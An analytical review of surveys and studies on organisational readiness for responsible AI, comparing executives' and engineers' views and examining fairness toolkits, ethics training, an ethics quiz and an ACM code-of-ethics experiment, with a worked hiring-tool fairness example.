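The operational score can also favour organisations that overlook a risk, because the researchers asked only about measures for risks the respondent had selected. Respondents most often selected privacy and data governance (51%), while only 29% selected discrimination and fairness. For example, a maker of hiring tools that doesn't see discrimination as a risk isn't asked whether it compares selection rates, so it can score higher than a more careful competitor that selects the risk but hasn't finished introducing the tests.

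Each additional risk that leaders selected was associated with an operational score about 0.65 points lower. Reuel and colleagues suggest that having more risks makes the work more complex. Alternatively, careful leaders may list more risks and be stricter about what counts as fully in operation. Either way, the difference is small, at about three points for five extra risks.

The paper also reports that organisations more exposed to regulation were less mature, but the opposite may be true. The questionnaire numbered answers from 1, for organisations already subject to AI regulation, to 4, for those that expected none, with 5 for "unsure". If the researchers kept this numbering, their negative coefficients mean that regulated organisations scored higher on maturity. The regressions imply an average answer of about 2.3, which fits the original numbering better than a reversed one, because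 the survey sought out organisations that saw AI risks or expected regulation. Higher scores under regulation would also match the interviews by Lee and colleagues, in which legal and company requirements were the reason for most privacy work.

### A policy at 98% of companies, and a way round it at 47%

Since early 2024, many companies have begun using AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, for example by sending emails or changing records. In September, EY (2026), one of the four largest accounting firms, announced a survey of senior AI executives under the headline that autonomous AI was outpacing oversight. The 202 respondents worked at listed US companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, gives the main results:

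- 98% had a formal AI governance policy.
- 47% said their company had bypassed governance at some point to meet a deployment deadline.
- 26% could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems.
- 36% had had an AI incident with material negative effects.

Hardly any company lacked a policy, so at least 44% must have had one and still bypassed their governance. The question doesn't distinguish companies that did this once from those that do it every month. But the true share could also be higher than 47%, because the figure in Gonzalez (2026), *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, covers only decision-makers who know that their organisation has done this. A team that skips a review to meet a deadline has little reason to tell them.

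The figure for unauthorised agents has a similar weakness, because executives whose monitoring misses such agents may believe there are none. For instance, a recruiter could connect an agent to the applicant database and let it sort the candidates, bypassing the ranking model that the company's engineers had tested. The company wouldn't notice unless it tracked which software had access to the data.

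Existing rules often don't cover even authorised agents. EconoTimes reports that 91% of the companies used agentic AI, and that 49% of those companies had not tailored their governance framework to it. A policy written before a company had agents might specify who approves a model, but not which records an agent may change.

*AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026) presents the results as a "confidence gap" that companies need to close. McLain is a deputy leader for AI in EY's assurance business, which sells independent checks of companies' accounts, controls or claims. If companies have policies but nobody has tested them, the obvious remedy is a service that EY offers.

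This interest doesn't make the figures wrong. Executives gain little by admitting that their company got round its own rules, so the 47% is in one respect more believable than the 98%. EY's interest matters more for which questions it asked and what it recommends. Neely reports, for example, that 92% of organisations that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and that the reviews changed deployment decisions. Such reviews may well be useful, but a company might send only its most worrying projects to them, and the result includes no comparison with an ordinary internal review, which might have found the same problems for less money.

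### Fewer companies pass when the question asks for more

Other surveys of leaders give much lower figures than 98%, mainly because they ask for more than a policy:

- In spring 2025, EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives, and only a third of companies had protocols covering every part of EY's own responsible AI framework. Yet 72% of the executives said they had "integrated and scaled AI" in most or all initiatives.
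- Accounting Today's *For AI governance, execution lags far behind ambition* describes a survey by AuditBoard, which sells governance software. A quarter of respondents said they had fully implemented an AI governance programme.
- Grant Thornton's *Without C-suite alignment, AI performance sputters* draws on a 2026 survey of 950 US executives. It reports that 78% of organisations lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days, which leaves 22% that had it.
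- EconoTimes also describes a newer survey by EY and Oxford Economics of 1,754 business and government leaders. Only 6% said they could monitor most or all of their AI agents, detect problems and recover from them.

These surveys had different respondents, so the order of the figures proves little by itself, but the same pattern appears within single surveys. In AuditBoard's, 92% were confident that they could see how their organisation used third-party AI, while 67% said it ran formal risk assessments of such AI, so at least a quarter were confident without reporting these assessments. "Ready" could also reasonably mean being able to stop an agent or cut off its access immediately, or having the full set of controls. In the survey by EY and Oxford Economics, 65% of leaders said they could do the first, more than ten times the share with the full set of controls.

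### Asking both levels the same question

To find out whether leaders are more optimistic than engineers, researchers would need to ask both the same question about the same companies. Some recent surveys come close. BriefGlance's *The AI Readiness Delusion* reports on a US survey of 324 people by the company X-Team, in which only 26% of engineers, developers and other individual contributors shared the executives' optimism. But that survey covered readiness for AI in general, and a company with excellent data and skilled developers could be ready in that sense without ever having tested a model for fairness.

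In May 2026, the software company Workiva asked more than 2,000 people how confident they were in AI output that goes into annual reports without human review. According to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*, 84% of executives and 76% of practitioners were at least somewhat confident. The eight-point gap is modest, and both groups may have been too confident, since 26% of the executives said internal audits had found AI errors that had reached investors, boards or other outside audiences. These practitioners worked in finance, law, risk and sustainability, and software engineers may be more or less confident than they were.

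Baldwin and colleagues surveyed both managers and engineers, but the managers' higher ratings were of their own familiarity with the principles, not of their employer. Researchers still need to ask managers and engineers at the same companies the same question about responsible AI readiness, which none of these three surveys did.

Comparing separate surveys is not a reliable way to tell whether leaders are more optimistic than practitioners. In the Swedish survey by Rani and colleagues, the 51 respondents' ratings of preparedness centred on 3 and 4 out of 5. The midpoint, 3.5, converts to 62.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, while the answers from leaders surveyed by Reuel and colleagues average about 70. Leaders would then seem to be 7.5 points more optimistic, but the two surveys measured readiness differently. Rani and colleagues asked a single broad question that respondents answered as they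 saw fit, whereas Reuel and colleagues used several detailed items with a description for each level. The Swedish questionnaire was also open to people at companies of any size, while Reuel and colleagues excluded companies with revenue under $500 million.

Company size alone can create a gap between leaders' and engineers' survey answers. Suppose leaders and engineers agree at every company, and 80% of both groups call their employer ready at large companies, compared with 40% at small ones. A survey of leaders at large companies would then report readiness 40 points higher than a survey of engineers at small companies. Size does seem to matter in practice. In a survey reported by Dataversity, a publisher on data management, only 36% of small firms had someone leading AI governance, while fewer than 60% of companies overall had designated governance roles.

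EY compared two of its own surveys in Singapore. All the Singapore respondents to its 2025 survey of executives said their organisation had integrated AI across most or all initiatives, or was doing so under a wider plan. In a study from November 2024, only 30% had fully integrated AI or selectively rolled it out in critical work. EY suggests that executives may see things differently from other people, but the difference may have little to do with rank. The 2024 study also included top executives, and took place several months earlier. The 2025 figure also includes companies that were still integrating AI, many of which the 2024 study could have placed at the pilot stage.

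### How leaders and engineers can both be right

An executive and an engineer at the same company can reasonably disagree about whether it is well prepared, because they see different parts of it. For example, a company might require each of its 20 AI systems to pass an ethics review. If 16 have passed and the other four all belong to one department, an executive may read that 80% of systems have passed, while an engineer in that department has never seen a review.

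Executives usually depend on other people's reports for information about readiness, and managers have some reason to soften bad news before passing it up. Few executives see test results themselves or know which tests a team dropped to save time. Many may not know what to look for either. EY (2025) asked senior executives to choose the right controls for five AI risks, and on average only 12% answered correctly. Chief risk officers did no better, at 11%. EY decided which answers were right, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but an executive who can't identify the right control is unlikely to notice that it is missing.

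Engineers also don't see everything their company does, such as its supplier contracts, the legal team's work or the plan for handling a serious incident. An engineer who gives the company a low rating could therefore be overlooking most of what it has done to prepare.

The difference in viewpoint may also explain why leaders seem more content with their staff. In the survey by Reuel and colleagues, only about 20% said they had too few people with skills in technical risk mitigation, and the figures for legal knowledge, governance and AI security were similar. This is hard to reconcile with the lack of expertise that Deng and colleagues found among responsible AI staff. An executive may judge by the number of people in relevant posts, while an engineer in one of those posts knows which problems they can't solve.

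Leaders and engineers can also disagree about who is responsible for readiness. Reuel and colleagues found that 88% of leaders held the developers of foundation models (large general models on which others build products) responsible for mitigating the risks of generative AI. A leader who believes this could think the company needs few measures of its own, but an engineer who builds a hiring tool on such a model may find that the model's developer never tested it on job applicants.

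Incentives also affect how people judge readiness. In a poll of technology leaders, EY (2026) found that 85% put speed to market ahead of exhaustive AI vetting, and that 52% of department-level AI initiatives ran without formal approval or oversight. An executive who sets that priority may see a shorter review as a sensible trade-off, while an engineer who has to release a model before finishing the tests is more likely to see it as a lack of preparation, especially if colleagues will blame them for any failure.

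But engineers do not always want more review. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) cites a survey by the software company OneTrust in which 96% said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project. In 2024, only 13% of the leaders surveyed by Reuel and colleagues said their organisation saw responsible AI as slowing innovation. The questions are too different to compare directly, since a company can value a process that has delayed one project. But people waiting for approval will probably notice the delay more than those who set up the process.

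Leaders are not always the more optimistic group. In EY's 2025 survey, one in five chief executives thought they had AI risk under control, compared with a third of their senior colleagues (Euronews, 2025). Chief executives may hear more from lawyers and regulators, or worry more because they would take the blame. A chief risk officer who wants a larger budget has reason to emphasise what is missing, while an engineer proud of the team's work may give a generous rating.

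These explanations are plausible, but the surveys didn't test them. Researchers could test them by asking executives and engineers at the same company about a particular event, such as whether the last model it released passed every review its policy required. If the two groups agree on what happened but still rate the company's readiness differently, they have different standards for readiness. If they disagree, at least one group is missing information, and the project's records could show which.

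## How practitioners judge training, guidelines and tools

Engineers have to work with the training, guidelines and tools their company provides, whatever its leaders believe about readiness. In the Swedish survey, most respondents rated their employer's frameworks 3 out of 5, but the rating doesn't show what they liked or found lacking. Deng and colleagues' August 2026 review of 161 studies is more informative because it discusses guidelines, documentation and toolkits separately.

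### What the review is based on

The reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed studies of people in industry. Two of the papers date from 2019 and 49 from 2024. The search ended in August 2025 and most of the studies concern conventional prediction models, so the review covers chatbots and agents much less.

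Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews (with 27 participants on average), 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Some combined methods. Only two ran controlled experiments, and three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people at their work. The review is therefore good evidence of the difficulties practitioners describe, but weak evidence of how common these are or whether a given course or tool leads to fairer systems.

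Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, where Fairlearn originated, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. They don't seem lenient towards toolkits, including Fairlearn, but they started their list from papers they knew, which will favour their own research community. Most participants in the reviewed studies were Western. The reviewers put the American presence at about 80% of papers in one place and 38% in another, and don't explain the difference.

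### More awareness, but too little skill and time

In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers hadn't thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work until a researcher asked. Some believed their work raised no ethical issues. Privacy was the main exception, because of data protection law, but they tended to see it as a matter for software in general. In more recent studies, even people with no formal role in responsible AI could explain why it mattered. The share of practitioners who considered fairness important was also larger in a 2024 survey by Oldfield and others than in a 2019 survey.

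Most of these comparisons involve different people. Companies have created more responsible AI jobs since 2019, so researchers may have found better-informed people to interview. Several studies also asked participants whether they had become more aware, and few people would say they had become less aware. Vaast's repeat interviews with the same 26 people avoid the first problem, but the interviewees described a change in the industry, not how much they had learned themselves. Awareness has probably risen, since new laws, company policies and news coverage would all have raised it, but the size of the increase is unknown.

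In early studies, fairness testing often depended on one motivated person, and some developers found bias by chance. Since 2023, more companies have had set procedures for fairness testing.

Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners lack expertise, and more than 120 report that companies give responsible AI work low priority. At least 81 therefore report both. A paper could count whether two interviewees mentioned the problem or all of them did, so these figures don't show how many practitioners reported it. Researchers also prompt such complaints when they ask about challenges. Still, practitioners made the same two complaints in 2019 and again in 2025, by which time much of the industry had adopted policies meant to address them.

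The missing expertise is often basic. In studies from 2021 to 2025, people who wanted to use fairness toolkits couldn't explain how the main measures differed. The low priority given to fairness work mostly means a lack of time. Product teams set the schedule and the budget, and whoever checks the system for bias has to work within them, so the checks stay superficial. The problem is worse in start-ups, which are trying to survive and have no dedicated team. A course in fairness testing would help with the missing expertise, but an engineer who has learned to test properly also needs more time to do it.

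### Which principles come up

The review is not quite right that privacy came first in all four surveys that compared how practitioners prioritise principles. In one of them, by Khan and colleagues, transparency came first and privacy third. Privacy still ranks high in most surveys, so its absence from one set of interviews is surprising.

*Responsible AI in the Software Industry* is based on interviews in June and early July 2024 with 25 people working on four AI projects at one South American software company with more than 1,200 employees. The researchers asked about daily routines, bias and testing, rather than about responsible AI directly, and then looked for principles in the answers. Participants gave transparency and accountability less attention than fairness, inclusiveness and reliability, and never mentioned privacy or security directly.

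The questions probably explain much of this. Participants had to describe how they identified bias and prevented discrimination, so they could hardly avoid discussing fairness, but none of the listed topics concerned data protection. The researchers also used GPT-4 Omni to extract relevant passages from the transcripts and checked a random 20% of the extracts. That check would catch wrong passages but could easily overlook relevant ones the model had missed. The lack of reported comments about privacy is therefore weak evidence that the company neglected it.

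When discussing fairness, participants described balancing their datasets and involving underrepresented groups, but one said the team "never had this stage of trying to identify whether there were really biases". A team can evidently collect varied data for the sake of fairness without ever comparing the results for different groups.

### Guidelines, checklists and documentation

Practitioners like guidelines that show them something they had missed. In a 2023 study, they said Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, which gives advice on designing AI products, helped them see risks to customers that they had overlooked. Their usual complaint is that guidelines are too general. In Jacques Bughin's 2024 survey of more than 1,000 executives, organisations struggled to apply guidelines published by big technology companies because these didn't correspond to particular stages of development.

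Checklists have the same weakness. Madaio, Chen and colleagues point out in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* that a checklist meant for every product can lack the relevance or detail people need to use it. The makers of a hiring tool can't tell from "Check for unfair outcomes" which groups to compare, at what stage, or how large a gap is too large. They could rewrite it as "compare selection rates by sex and age group before each release, and stop if any ratio is below 0.8". According to the review, data scientists and product managers now adapt checklist items and build them into their existing tools, which they rarely did in earlier studies. But whoever rewrites the item must already understand selection rates, so teams without that knowledge get the least help from a general checklist.

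Documentation such as model cards has also become more common. Before 2022, many teams wrote little down, so their colleagues struggled to interpret evaluation results or explain what a model did. Some companies now include documentation in employees' performance targets. Practitioners complain that each team has its own format, that nobody is sure who should update the documents, and that models change faster than the documents do. Some worry that they are filling in forms for compliance when they should be thinking about the system.

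Documentation also tends to start too late. A hiring tool's model card might list selection rates but leave out the team's earlier decision to train the tool on applicants whom past recruiters had hired. That decision could be the cause of any unfairness.

### Toolkits that fit the workflow

Before 2022, few practitioners in the reviewed studies had used fairness toolkits or interpretability tools such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each piece of information contributed to a model's output. Since 2023, many studies have found practitioners using both kinds of tool at work. These practitioners appreciate not having to program everything themselves.

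In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched 11 practitioners try the fairness toolkits Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360 for the first time and surveyed 56 others. Ten of the 11 said a toolkit had to fit easily into how they already worked. Eight noticed that Fairlearn resembled scikit-learn, a popular library for building models. Some liked that AIF360 offers more than 71 measures of bias, but participants also wanted to know which measure to use and why, preferably in terms they could repeat to a manager. Several praised Fairlearn's charts for this reason, although its developers were no longer working on them.

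Some participants changed the task to suit the toolkit. Of the seven who had set up their model to predict a number, five switched to predicting a category because both toolkits supported that better. Makers of a hiring tool who did the same would replace each applicant's score with "interview" or "don't interview" to make the tool easier to test.

Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024), in *From Expectation to Habit*, asked 181 software practitioners on Prolific what made them use fairness toolkits. Practitioners were more likely to intend to use a toolkit if they expected it to help them in their job or had a habit of using toolkits. Habit was also the best predictor of how often they reported using toolkits. Ease of use, support from the employer and the opinions of colleagues had no significant effect.

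The finding about ease of use may not apply to beginners, because the researchers preferred participants who already knew such toolkits well. The result for habit is nearly circular, since anyone who uses a tool every week will probably call it a habit. The result for employers' support conflicts with the review, which says Voria and colleagues found that fairness testing becomes habitual especially where organisations support it.

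Fitting the workflow is only part of what people ask for. Many aids are too abstract for real projects, and practitioners find that even concrete tools suit some projects much better than others:

- Most tools evaluate a finished model's output. Few help with earlier work, such as labelling data or choosing which information the model will use.
- Industries differ in what they need. Banks face limits on collecting demographic data and have their own legal definitions of discrimination, while hospitals want tools that take account of clinical guidelines.
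- Standard fairness measures suit yes-or-no decisions. They are little use for judging whether a chatbot's tone is manipulative, or how a recommendation system changes as users respond to it.

A hiring tool that ranks applicants can have the last of these problems. Suppose it shortlists 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio of selection rates is 1, the ideal value. If the tool ranks all 40 men above all 40 women, a recruiter who reads only the first 40 applications will see none from women.

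Nineteen of the 161 papers proposed aids for a particular stage of development, industry or kind of system. Researchers often designed these with practitioners, and some were well received. One team worked with developers and compliance specialists on a template for assessing an AI system's impact, and users praised it for matching both the EU's AI Act and their existing procedures. Most such work focuses on stages of development, and there is still little for particular industries or products.

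### How a well-liked toolkit can mislead

An engineer can sincerely give a toolkit the highest rating and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose the makers of a hiring tool try to avoid sex discrimination by deleting the sex column before they train the model. The model still learns from past decisions to give applicants lower scores for career breaks of more than a year. Of the 100 men and 100 women who apply, 10 men and 40 women have taken such a break. The tool puts forward half of the applicants without a break of that length and a tenth of those with one.

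That makes 46 men and 34 women. The ratio is 0.74, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule even though sex was not one of the model's inputs. The career break acted as a proxy, meaning it partly stood in for sex. Deleting the sex column also keeps a toolkit from detecting the problem, so the team should have kept the column for testing, even if the model didn't use it.

Trying to make a model fair by removing sensitive information, without considering proxies for it, is a common mistake. In the 2022 study by Deng and colleagues, 11 participants had to predict which pupils at Portuguese secondary schools needed extra tutoring. Nine assumed that sex was sensitive information. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such information, and none of the seven considered proxies. All 11 participants had met fairness problems in their own jobs. The seven made their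 choice while preparing the data, so the toolkits didn't cause the mistake, but a warning in the software might have helped.

Suppose the team now restores the column and runs every measure in the toolkit. To calculate some of them, it needs to know which applicants were suitable, so it uses the judgements of recruiters, who considered 50 of the men and 40 of the women suitable.

| Measure | Men | Women |
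|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the tool put forward | 46% | 34% |
| Share of suitable applicants whom it put forward | 80% (40 of 50) | 75% (30 of 40) |
| Share of all applicants whom it classified correctly | 84% | 86% |

An engineer who reports only the last row can say that the tool works slightly better for women. The second row looks nearly fair too, but whether that is reassuring depends on how well the recruiters judged applicants, which no toolkit can calculate. If they judged well, the small gap is a good sign. If they also marked people down for career breaks, the bias is already in the definition of "suitable" and does not show in the second and third rows. Someone who runs all of the more than 71 available measures will very likely find a favourable one.

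Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, saw practitioners do much the same. In spring 2022 they asked 30 people to build a model to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. Participants found the toolkits extremely useful, but 12 of the 30 used them uncritically, applying every available measure without considering what it meant and accepting a model if certain measures, often picked arbitrarily, came out well. These participants seem to have trusted the software. The study doesn't show that any of them meant to mislead, although the review describes such people as trying to "falsely justify" a model's fairness.

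Uncritical use was more common among beginners. Six of the ten people new to fairness work did this, as did four of nine with some experience and two of 11 with a lot. More than half of the experienced participants also volunteered concerns about toolkits, for example that they narrow people's view of what can go wrong. The groups are small, and an exercise during an interview isn't the same as a real project. But if the pattern holds more widely, engineers could rate their company's toolkits lower as they learn more about fairness.

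Practitioners make similar mistakes with interpretability tools. In a 2020 study by Kaur and others, data scientists trusted charts they didn't fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. Studies from 2023 to 2025 found the same kind of overconfidence.

### Training that makes people more careful

How participants had learned about fairness seemed to affect how they approached the hospital exercise. Half of those who had learned the fairness measures mainly from code looked at all of them without considering what they meant. All ten participants who had discussed fairness at length with researchers or colleagues from other fields chose measures to suit the case. One person whose course had used case studies spotted several possible harms, while four who had learned about toolkits on an ethics course mentioned none. The groups are very small, and people who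 seek out such discussions may be more careful to begin with, but the results suggest that a course can teach people to use a toolkit without teaching them when to distrust it.

The beginners improved during the session. They rarely raised fairness in the first task, but after a tutorial on a toolkit they discussed possible bias and the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The improvement can't all be attributed to the toolkit, because no group of beginners attempted both tasks without the tutorial. Some said they had learned more from the interviewer's questions than from the software, which is consistent with discussion being a more effective way to teach.

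Many practitioners turn to toolkits designed to calculate fairness measures to learn about fairness itself, because they have had little other training. In the 2022 survey, 32 of 39 respondents said they would explore a toolkit to learn about fairness concepts. Five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, while 15 said it had none and 11 weren't sure. The review includes many calls for companies to provide more training, and one 2024 study recommends mentors and groups of colleagues who can help with problems as they arise.

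Ratings of training, like those in the survey by Pant and colleagues, don't necessarily show which kind works best. A practitioner might reasonably rate a practical toolkit course above a seminar full of awkward questions, even if the seminar would do more to prevent the mistakes in the hiring example.

### Responsible AI as situated practice

In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue that responsible AI is a situated practice, meaning that people work out what a principle requires as they deal with particular data, users and employers. On this view, two engineers can both be committed to privacy and do opposite things. Most of this research assumes that a company adopts a principle and then either does or doesn't put it into practice, which Do-Ngoc and Carmel think is too simple.

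One study interviewed 14 people between October 2025 and February 2026, all of whom worked on AI systems to combat human trafficking. Nearly everyone in that field wants to prevent harm, so differences in their practices are less likely to come from indifference. One participant's organisation had built a chatbot for people who might be victims. It had a quick-exit button and no user accounts, because an abuser could be watching. An investigator who was trying to protect the same people wanted to combine as much personal data as possible to find victims, and thought strict data protection got in the way.

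Some important ethical decisions looked like technical ones. The makers of a screening tool for workers considered collecting photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff were in favour, but the team decided that the risk to workers was too great. Somebody who inspected the finished tool would not know that the team had considered using photographs.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel distinguish four points at which an ethical concern can be lost, each of which needs a different remedy. Applied to the hiring tool, they might look like this:

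| Where the concern is lost | What happens | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Nobody realises that career breaks could stand in for sex | Involving people who know how women's careers differ |
| Judgement | The team sees the problem but puts the release date first | Recording the trade-off, the reasons and who decided |
| Action | An engineer wants to delay the release but has no authority to | Giving someone the time and power to stop it |
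| Becoming part of the system | The engineer writes a test, then leaves, and nobody runs it again | Making a named person responsible for maintaining it |

This suggests that raising awareness is not always the answer. An engineer without the authority to delay a release would gain little from another ethics course. This also fits the review's finding that lack of expertise and low priority are both widespread, since a company can have either problem or both.

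The evidence for the broader theory is weaker. The study relied on what 14 people said, without observing them at work, so it can't show how closely their accounts match what happened. Police investigators and charities also have different goals from ordinary software companies. Even in this group, one participant who worked in business software said that most companies acted because of pressure from investors, and that revenue had to come first. At a typical software company, low priority may explain most of the failures without a new theory.

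The idea of a gap is still useful under this theory. If a company requires a selection-rate test before every release and then releases a model without one, its practice falls short of its rule, even if the decision seemed sensible to those involved. The four points are probably best understood as places where such a gap can occur. Without the idea of a gap, it would be hard to say that anyone had got a principle wrong, because they could always reply that they had interpreted it for their own situation. If teams recorded their reasons and the options they rejected, as the paper proposes, other people could at least challenge the interpretation.

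They also suggest that a checklist alone may be too rigid for these decisions, though they didn't compare teams that had one with teams that didn't. Two checklist items could have prevented much of the trouble in the hiring example by requiring the team to keep the sex column for testing and to choose and justify a fairness measure before seeing any results. But the team couldn't have learned from any checklist whether the recruiters had judged career breaks fairly. It would have had to ask someone who knew how they had made their decisions.

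## Self-ratings set beside tests, experiments and project records

Nearly all the evidence on how well practitioners understand responsible AI is self-reported. A few researchers have instead quizzed practitioners, run experiments on their decisions, or read their projects' code and logs.

### A quiz that nearly everyone passed

Pant, Hoda and McIntosh (2024), in *Raising AI Ethics Awareness through an AI Ethics Quiz for Software Practitioners*, ran two one-hour workshops at an Australian IT company, one in person and one online. Twenty-nine employees took part in the research, 18 of whom had never developed AI. One author led a team at the company and invited colleagues, but did not see the raw answers.

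Each workshop began with a 20-minute talk on AI ethics. Participants then filled in a questionnaire about themselves, took the quiz, discussed the best answers with an instructor and filled in a second questionnaire. The quiz had four scenarios and 13 questions, each with four possible answers. An answer earned four points if it was "ideal", three if "less than ideal", two if "bearable" and one if "least desirable".

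The average score was 46.17 out of 52, or 89%. One person got full marks, one got 30 points, and everyone else scored above 75%. The researchers conclude that participants had a strong grasp of AI ethics, but the scoring is generous. Because even the worst answer earns a point, someone who guessed at random would average 62.5%, which is labelled a "very good attempt". Someone who chose the ideal answer once and the second-best answer 12 times would score 40, enough to be labelled an AI ethics expert.

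The average also doesn't show how often people chose the ideal answer. The same average could come from choosing it on about seven of the 13 questions and the second-best answer on the rest, or from choosing it on 11 and the worst answer on the other two. And because the talk came first, the scores show what people could do just after a lecture on the subject.

One participant objected to marking something as subjective as ethics against an objective scale. The quiz's ten designers had agreed on the ideal answers, so a score measures agreement with the designers. That still has some value, since a practitioner who often disagrees with ten people who have thought about the problem has probably missed something. Another participant made a better criticism, asking for harder questions that "test peoples' priorities". Workshop participants lose nothing by choosing the answer that delays a hiring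 tool until someone has tested its selection rates. The quiz can test whether people recognise a good answer, but not whether they would think of it themselves or act on it with a deadline the next day.

### Reported learning and measured knowledge

The claim that participants learned something rests entirely on their own accounts, because they took the quiz only once. The paper reports large increases, which it calculates by subtracting the answers to one question from the answers to a different one:

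| Subject | Before the quiz: agreed that they had it | After the quiz: agreed that the quiz had improved it | Increase reported, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of AI ethics | 21 of 29 | 27 of 29 | 20.7 |
| Good understanding of AI ethics | 15 of 29 | 27 of 29 | 41.4 |
| Confidence in ethical decisions | 8 of 29 | 25 of 29 | 58.7 |

These differences don't measure learning. If only half the participants had said that the quiz improved their awareness, the same subtraction would have shown awareness falling by 22 points, even if nobody had become less aware. To measure learning, the researchers would have needed to give participants a comparable quiz before the talk. Nearly everyone reported benefiting, though that share may be slightly inflated because the workshop ran over time and the researchers excluded people who left before the second questionnaire.

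Participants used the same ID number throughout, so Pant, Hoda and McIntosh could have compared each person's self-rating with their score, but they don't report whether the two were correlated. The totals do show that a low self-rating didn't mean a low score on this quiz. Of the 21 people who had not agreed that they were confident in making ethical decisions, at least 20 scored above 75%. Seven people had said they were aware of none of Australia's eight AI ethics principles, even though the talk had just introduced them, and at least six of them also scored above 75%.

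This could mean that many participants underrated themselves, but it is at least as likely that the quiz was too easy to separate people who knew the subject from people who didn't. A harder test can give the opposite impression. For example, on average only 12% of executives correctly answered EY's questions about AI risk controls. A useful comparison of self-rated and tested knowledge would need questions that some practitioners get wrong. It would also need more people, because with 29 participants a measured correlation of 0.3 could reflect anything from no link to a fairly strong one of about 0.6.

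### Confidence in particular tasks

The first questionnaire also shows how much self-ratings depend on what people are asked to rate. The same 29 people answered all three questions. Of these, 72% said they were aware of AI ethics, 52% that they understood it well and 28% that they were confident in making ethical decisions about AI. The company would have looked well informed if the survey had asked only about awareness, and in urgent need of training if it had asked only about confidence.

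Evans and Maris's 2026 survey was part of AIOLIA, a European project on putting AI ethics into practice. Respondents' confidence varied between tasks, and they found it particularly hard to turn an ethical requirement into a design measure. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* gives no figures from the survey, so it doesn't show how much less confident they were about this task. The training they asked for fits this difficulty, since they wanted to learn by doing, with concrete tools and realistic, sufficiently complex cases.

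The paper's own training programme divides the work into four tasks, for which an engineer working on a hiring tool might rate their confidence like this:

| Task | In the hiring tool | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify an ethical issue | Notice that the ranking may put women at a disadvantage | 5 |
| Link it to a requirement | Recognise this as a question of fairness | 4 |
| Choose a measure | Decide how to test and correct the ranking | 2 |
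| Recognise a conflict | See that the test needs data on applicants' sex, which affects privacy | 2 |

The average is 3.25, but an overall rating of 3 would not show that this engineer mainly needs training in the last two tasks.

People can be confident about a task they do badly, even when they rate each task separately. The AIOLIA trainers saw some signs of this in 11 pilot sessions between April and October 2026. According to the paper, practitioners may feel fairly confident that they can recognise requirements, but participants in early sessions had trouble linking the issues they found to them. Technical experts sometimes concentrated on one technical problem and overlooked other concerns. Someone who does this can't easily correct their self-rating, because they don't know what they have missed.

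The trainers' observations are only suggestive. They kept informal notes and didn't measure learning, and only one session, with 15 people, was for working AI researchers and engineers. The participants also may not have answered the survey. In a stronger study, engineers would rate their confidence in each of the four tasks and do all four on the same case, so that their ratings could be compared with their performance.

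### Does reading a code of ethics change decisions?

Practitioners who know the right answer may still act differently. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether a written code of ethics influences such decisions. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, first adopted a code in 1972 and, at the time of the study, was updating it for the first time since 1992.

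The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the US with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers gave 78 of them, chosen at random, a short version of the ACM code to read, with a link to the full text, and described the code as the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other 90 only that the company had strong ethical standards.

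All participants then read 11 short dilemmas about matters such as collecting user data, code quality and honesty towards customers. The researchers based most of them on questions that developers had posted online and took the others from an earlier study of business students. They preferred dilemmas on which people in a pilot had disagreed, since a code of ethics can't change much if everyone already makes the same choice. For each dilemma, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

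The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an inspection. These are the numbers who said they would write test-evading software:

| Group | Read the code | Did not read the code |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
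| Professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |

(The paper labels the two answers only A and B, but A must be writing the software. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write it, and only 16 students did not choose B.)

Overall, 33% of those who had read the code and 31% of those who hadn't would write the software. The sample is too small to show that the code has no effect. The result is consistent with the code lowering the share by about 12 percentage points, a worthwhile reduction, or raising it by about 16.

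Of the 105 professionals, 100 said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation, yet 42 said they would write software to cheat a test, so at least 37 gave both answers. They weren't necessarily being dishonest, because somebody can value ethics and still do what an employer asks. The question about cheating also offered only two options, which left no room for other responses, such as reporting the request to a regulator. But if the survey had covered only the importance of ethics, it would not have distinguished these people from colleagues who would refuse to write the software.

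### One short reading

One obvious objection to the experiment is that a single short reading is a weak treatment. Companies that take a code seriously explain it in training, refer to it in project reviews and penalise people who break it. The experiment did not try to reproduce any of this. The comparison group had also just read that the company had strong ethical standards, which may have put them in a similar frame of mind. If both groups became more careful, comparing them would not show it.

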